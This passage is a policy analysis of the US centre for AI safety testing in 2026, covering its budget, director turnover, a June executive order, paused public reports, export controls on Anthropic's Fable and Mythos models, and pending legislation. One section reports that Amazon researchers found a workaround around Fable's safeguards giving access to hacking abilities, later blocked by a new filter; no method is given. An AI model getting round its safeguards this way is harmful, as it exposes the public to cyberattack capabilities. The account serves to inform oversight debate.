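The loan explains why published comparisons with UK AISI disagree. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the centre's funding, while *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, says about eight times. A British budget of around $85 million would fit both claims, since it is 5.7 times the centre's $15 million with the loan and 8.5 times its $10 million without it. The larger ratio is the better long-term guide because the loan will run out.

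Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times the centre's staff. If that refers to all of the institute's roughly 250 employees, the centre has about 80 people at most, and may well have fewer. If each post costs $350,000, as the Institute for Progress assumed, $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 43, with nothing left for computing power.

Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

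### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he lasted only four days. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still onboarding.

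Burns had worked for Anthropic, whose models the centre tests. That was a reasonable objection to him, but the department could have dealt with it by keeping him out of decisions about the company. Instead, it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall knew how to manage government science, but the centre lost Burns's recent experience inside two of the companies whose models it tests.

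On 5 May the centre announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By 11 May the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first produced an error message and later led to the centre's home page.

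Commerce did not explain the deletion. The deletion does not show that the agreements had ended, and the centre continued to test models. But outsiders have few other ways to find out what companies have promised when the promises are voluntary.

### What the June order gave to other agencies

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Its text does not mention the centre.

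The order puts three departments in charge of the government's work on frontier models: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). It gave them 60 days to develop the secret test of models' hacking abilities and design the voluntary framework under which companies offer early access. The Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, is one of several offices they must consult.

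Commerce has even less say over which models count as "covered". The NSA's director decides after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and, where appropriate, other War Department officials. The order does not name Commerce or NIST among those to be consulted.

The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its members would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which are real and decide which to repair first.

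The order is mostly about hacking, so the NSA's role makes more technical sense than the Treasury's, which is harder to justify. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, calls the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

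The order also provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the next fiscal year. It was unclear which organisations would do technical work such as building the hacking test, so the lead agencies might still need the centre's engineers.

### Which reports stopped?

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Officials were increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The centre could still test models and share its results inside the government.

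The centre still published some assessments during the pause. On 17 July it released one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, nine days after completing it. CAISI (2026) judged the model's overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. The same month the centre published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" can therefore apply only to the period after July.

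Both reports were about Chinese models, so the pause seems to have affected American ones most. The reports on Chinese models may also have been incomplete. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August because the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on Chinese models' censorship and propaganda. Trump's own AI Action Plan had called for the centre to study these. The online summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment covers abilities, safeguards and security but not censorship.

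The complaints came from both parties. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported giving the NSA a role but asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that companies and other researchers build on the centre's findings and that businesses use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models.

Secrecy makes sense for a report that explains how to get a model to write an attack, but less so for one that covers only how well a model's safeguards held. A testing body that can't give orders depends heavily on publication, because a company may fix a fault to keep it out of a published government report.

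### Who decided to restrict Mythos and Fable?

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

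Whether this was justified depended partly on how much the workaround would help an attacker. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

Anthropic disagreed, saying that older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw in one case, but every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5.

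The centre was well placed to settle this. Its evaluators could give the Amazon prompts to Fable and several older models, then compare the results. They could also try the workaround on harder targets that only Mythos could normally attack. If Fable did no better than the older models on either test, restricting it would do little to protect anyone.

Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall was briefed on the model's abilities. But the results apparently had little influence. Citing Politico, Transformer says the first discussions included Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, three White House aides and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, three days after the ban.

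Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence that also involved David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, and several business leaders.

The centre did contribute to the repair by testing the safeguards before and after Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon method in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

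Anthropic announced that the centre's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The public has only the company's account of what the researchers found. If it is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which had prompted the ban, though strong safeguards can still have a flaw worth fixing.

Politicians and senior officials should make decisions like this one, because export controls affect trade and diplomacy as well as security. But they should see the test results first. Transformer also reports that the administration barely involved the centre when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

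The companies' safety reports suggest that the US centre has contributed less technically than UK AISI. The reports for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the US centre found. This may be partly because UK AISI has more staff, and the US centre may have reported some vulnerabilities privately.

### Another director leaves

Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. Rozen of Reuters reported that Commerce gave no reason. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced out both Burns and Fall, but Commerce called Fall's departure a resignation.

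NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting director (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had taken charge of NIST three weeks earlier (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and he still held both jobs in November. He has the technical background to understand the centre's work, but he also runs the rest of a $1.85 billion agency.

### Is it better to be close to the White House?

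In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that he announced the force after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies.

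Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because there may be no record of who asked for a change. If a White House aide asks an evaluator to downgrade a fault from severe to moderate, the evaluator may not know whether she has to obey.

Others think the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money. UK AISI's experience gives some support to this view. Like the American centre, it has no legal power over developers, but Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was its chief technology officer. A lack of legal power therefore can't fully explain why the American centre has so little influence. It has also lacked a senior official who wants its evidence before making a decision.

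The centre's formal separation from the White House had not protected its independence. White House officials stopped its reports, and reportedly removed Burns, while it answered to the Commerce Department. Closer contact might at least get test results to decision-makers. But the UK institute also publishes, so outsiders can check some of what it tells ministers. If the American centre gains access to the White House but still cannot publish its findings on American models, it will have given up a good deal for influence that could disappear with the next chief of staff.

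### What a law would secure

Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would write the centre's existing work into law. A president could then not abolish the centre without Congress, and engineers might be more willing to join a body with a secure future.

Developers could still refuse to hand over a model, and officials could still ignore the results. The Congressional Research Service mentions a separate bill that would require testing of certain models before release, which would address the first problem but not the second.

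A law that only listed the centre's duties would still allow most of what happened in 2026. To prevent a repeat, Congress could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish an unclassified summary of each major test or explain to Congress why it had not. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill wanted a fixed term for the head of an offshore safety authority for similar reasons.

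### What more money would buy

H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year, double the current appropriation. At the cost per post assumed by the Institute for Progress, that would pay for about 57 posts, again with no money for computers. Obernolte himself thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, which is more than the institute's estimate of $84 million.

Accounts differ on why the bill authorises only $20 million. FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Transformer's sources blame a procedural rule that kept the bill below a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Both may be true. Either way, the bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget law.

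Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He wants it to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", but these would bring conflicts of interest and constant retraining, as other short-term posts do.

A larger budget would let the centre test more models and test them more thoroughly. It probably wouldn't have changed the decision on Fable, because the centre had apparently already tested the model.

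### Where else could the centre go?

H.R. 9363 also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, either to another part of Commerce or into its own agency within the department. Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would move it out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, authorise $100 million and have it license the private verifiers. The director of a separate agency would report to the Commerce Secretary through fewer layers of management.

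If the centre left NIST, it would lose the benefit of the reputation for impartial measurement that NIST has built over more than a century. Companies may also share secrets more readily with NIST than with an agency that could punish them.

Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre from the Commerce Department to Energy, War or State, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and its officials may not welcome a finding that a profitable model is dangerous. Energy looks the most suitable because it has expertise in national security and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The War Department has declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, so Anthropic would have reason to doubt that testers there would treat it fairly.

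None of these departments is independent of the president, who could still overrule the centre's advice or replace its leaders. Moving the centre could also take up much of the small team's time when it should be testing new models.

### The bills after the November elections

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 26 June 2026). Like the bill to revive OTA, it will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

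The larger draft is less likely to pass in its original form. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Most Democrats considered that provision too broad, and by July it had almost ended the draft's chances. Obernolte and Trahan have since tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, so a version that overrides state laws so broadly is unlikely to pass. The parts about the centre have a better chance. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, said in June that she would have supported raising its budget to $100 million. A new law would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.
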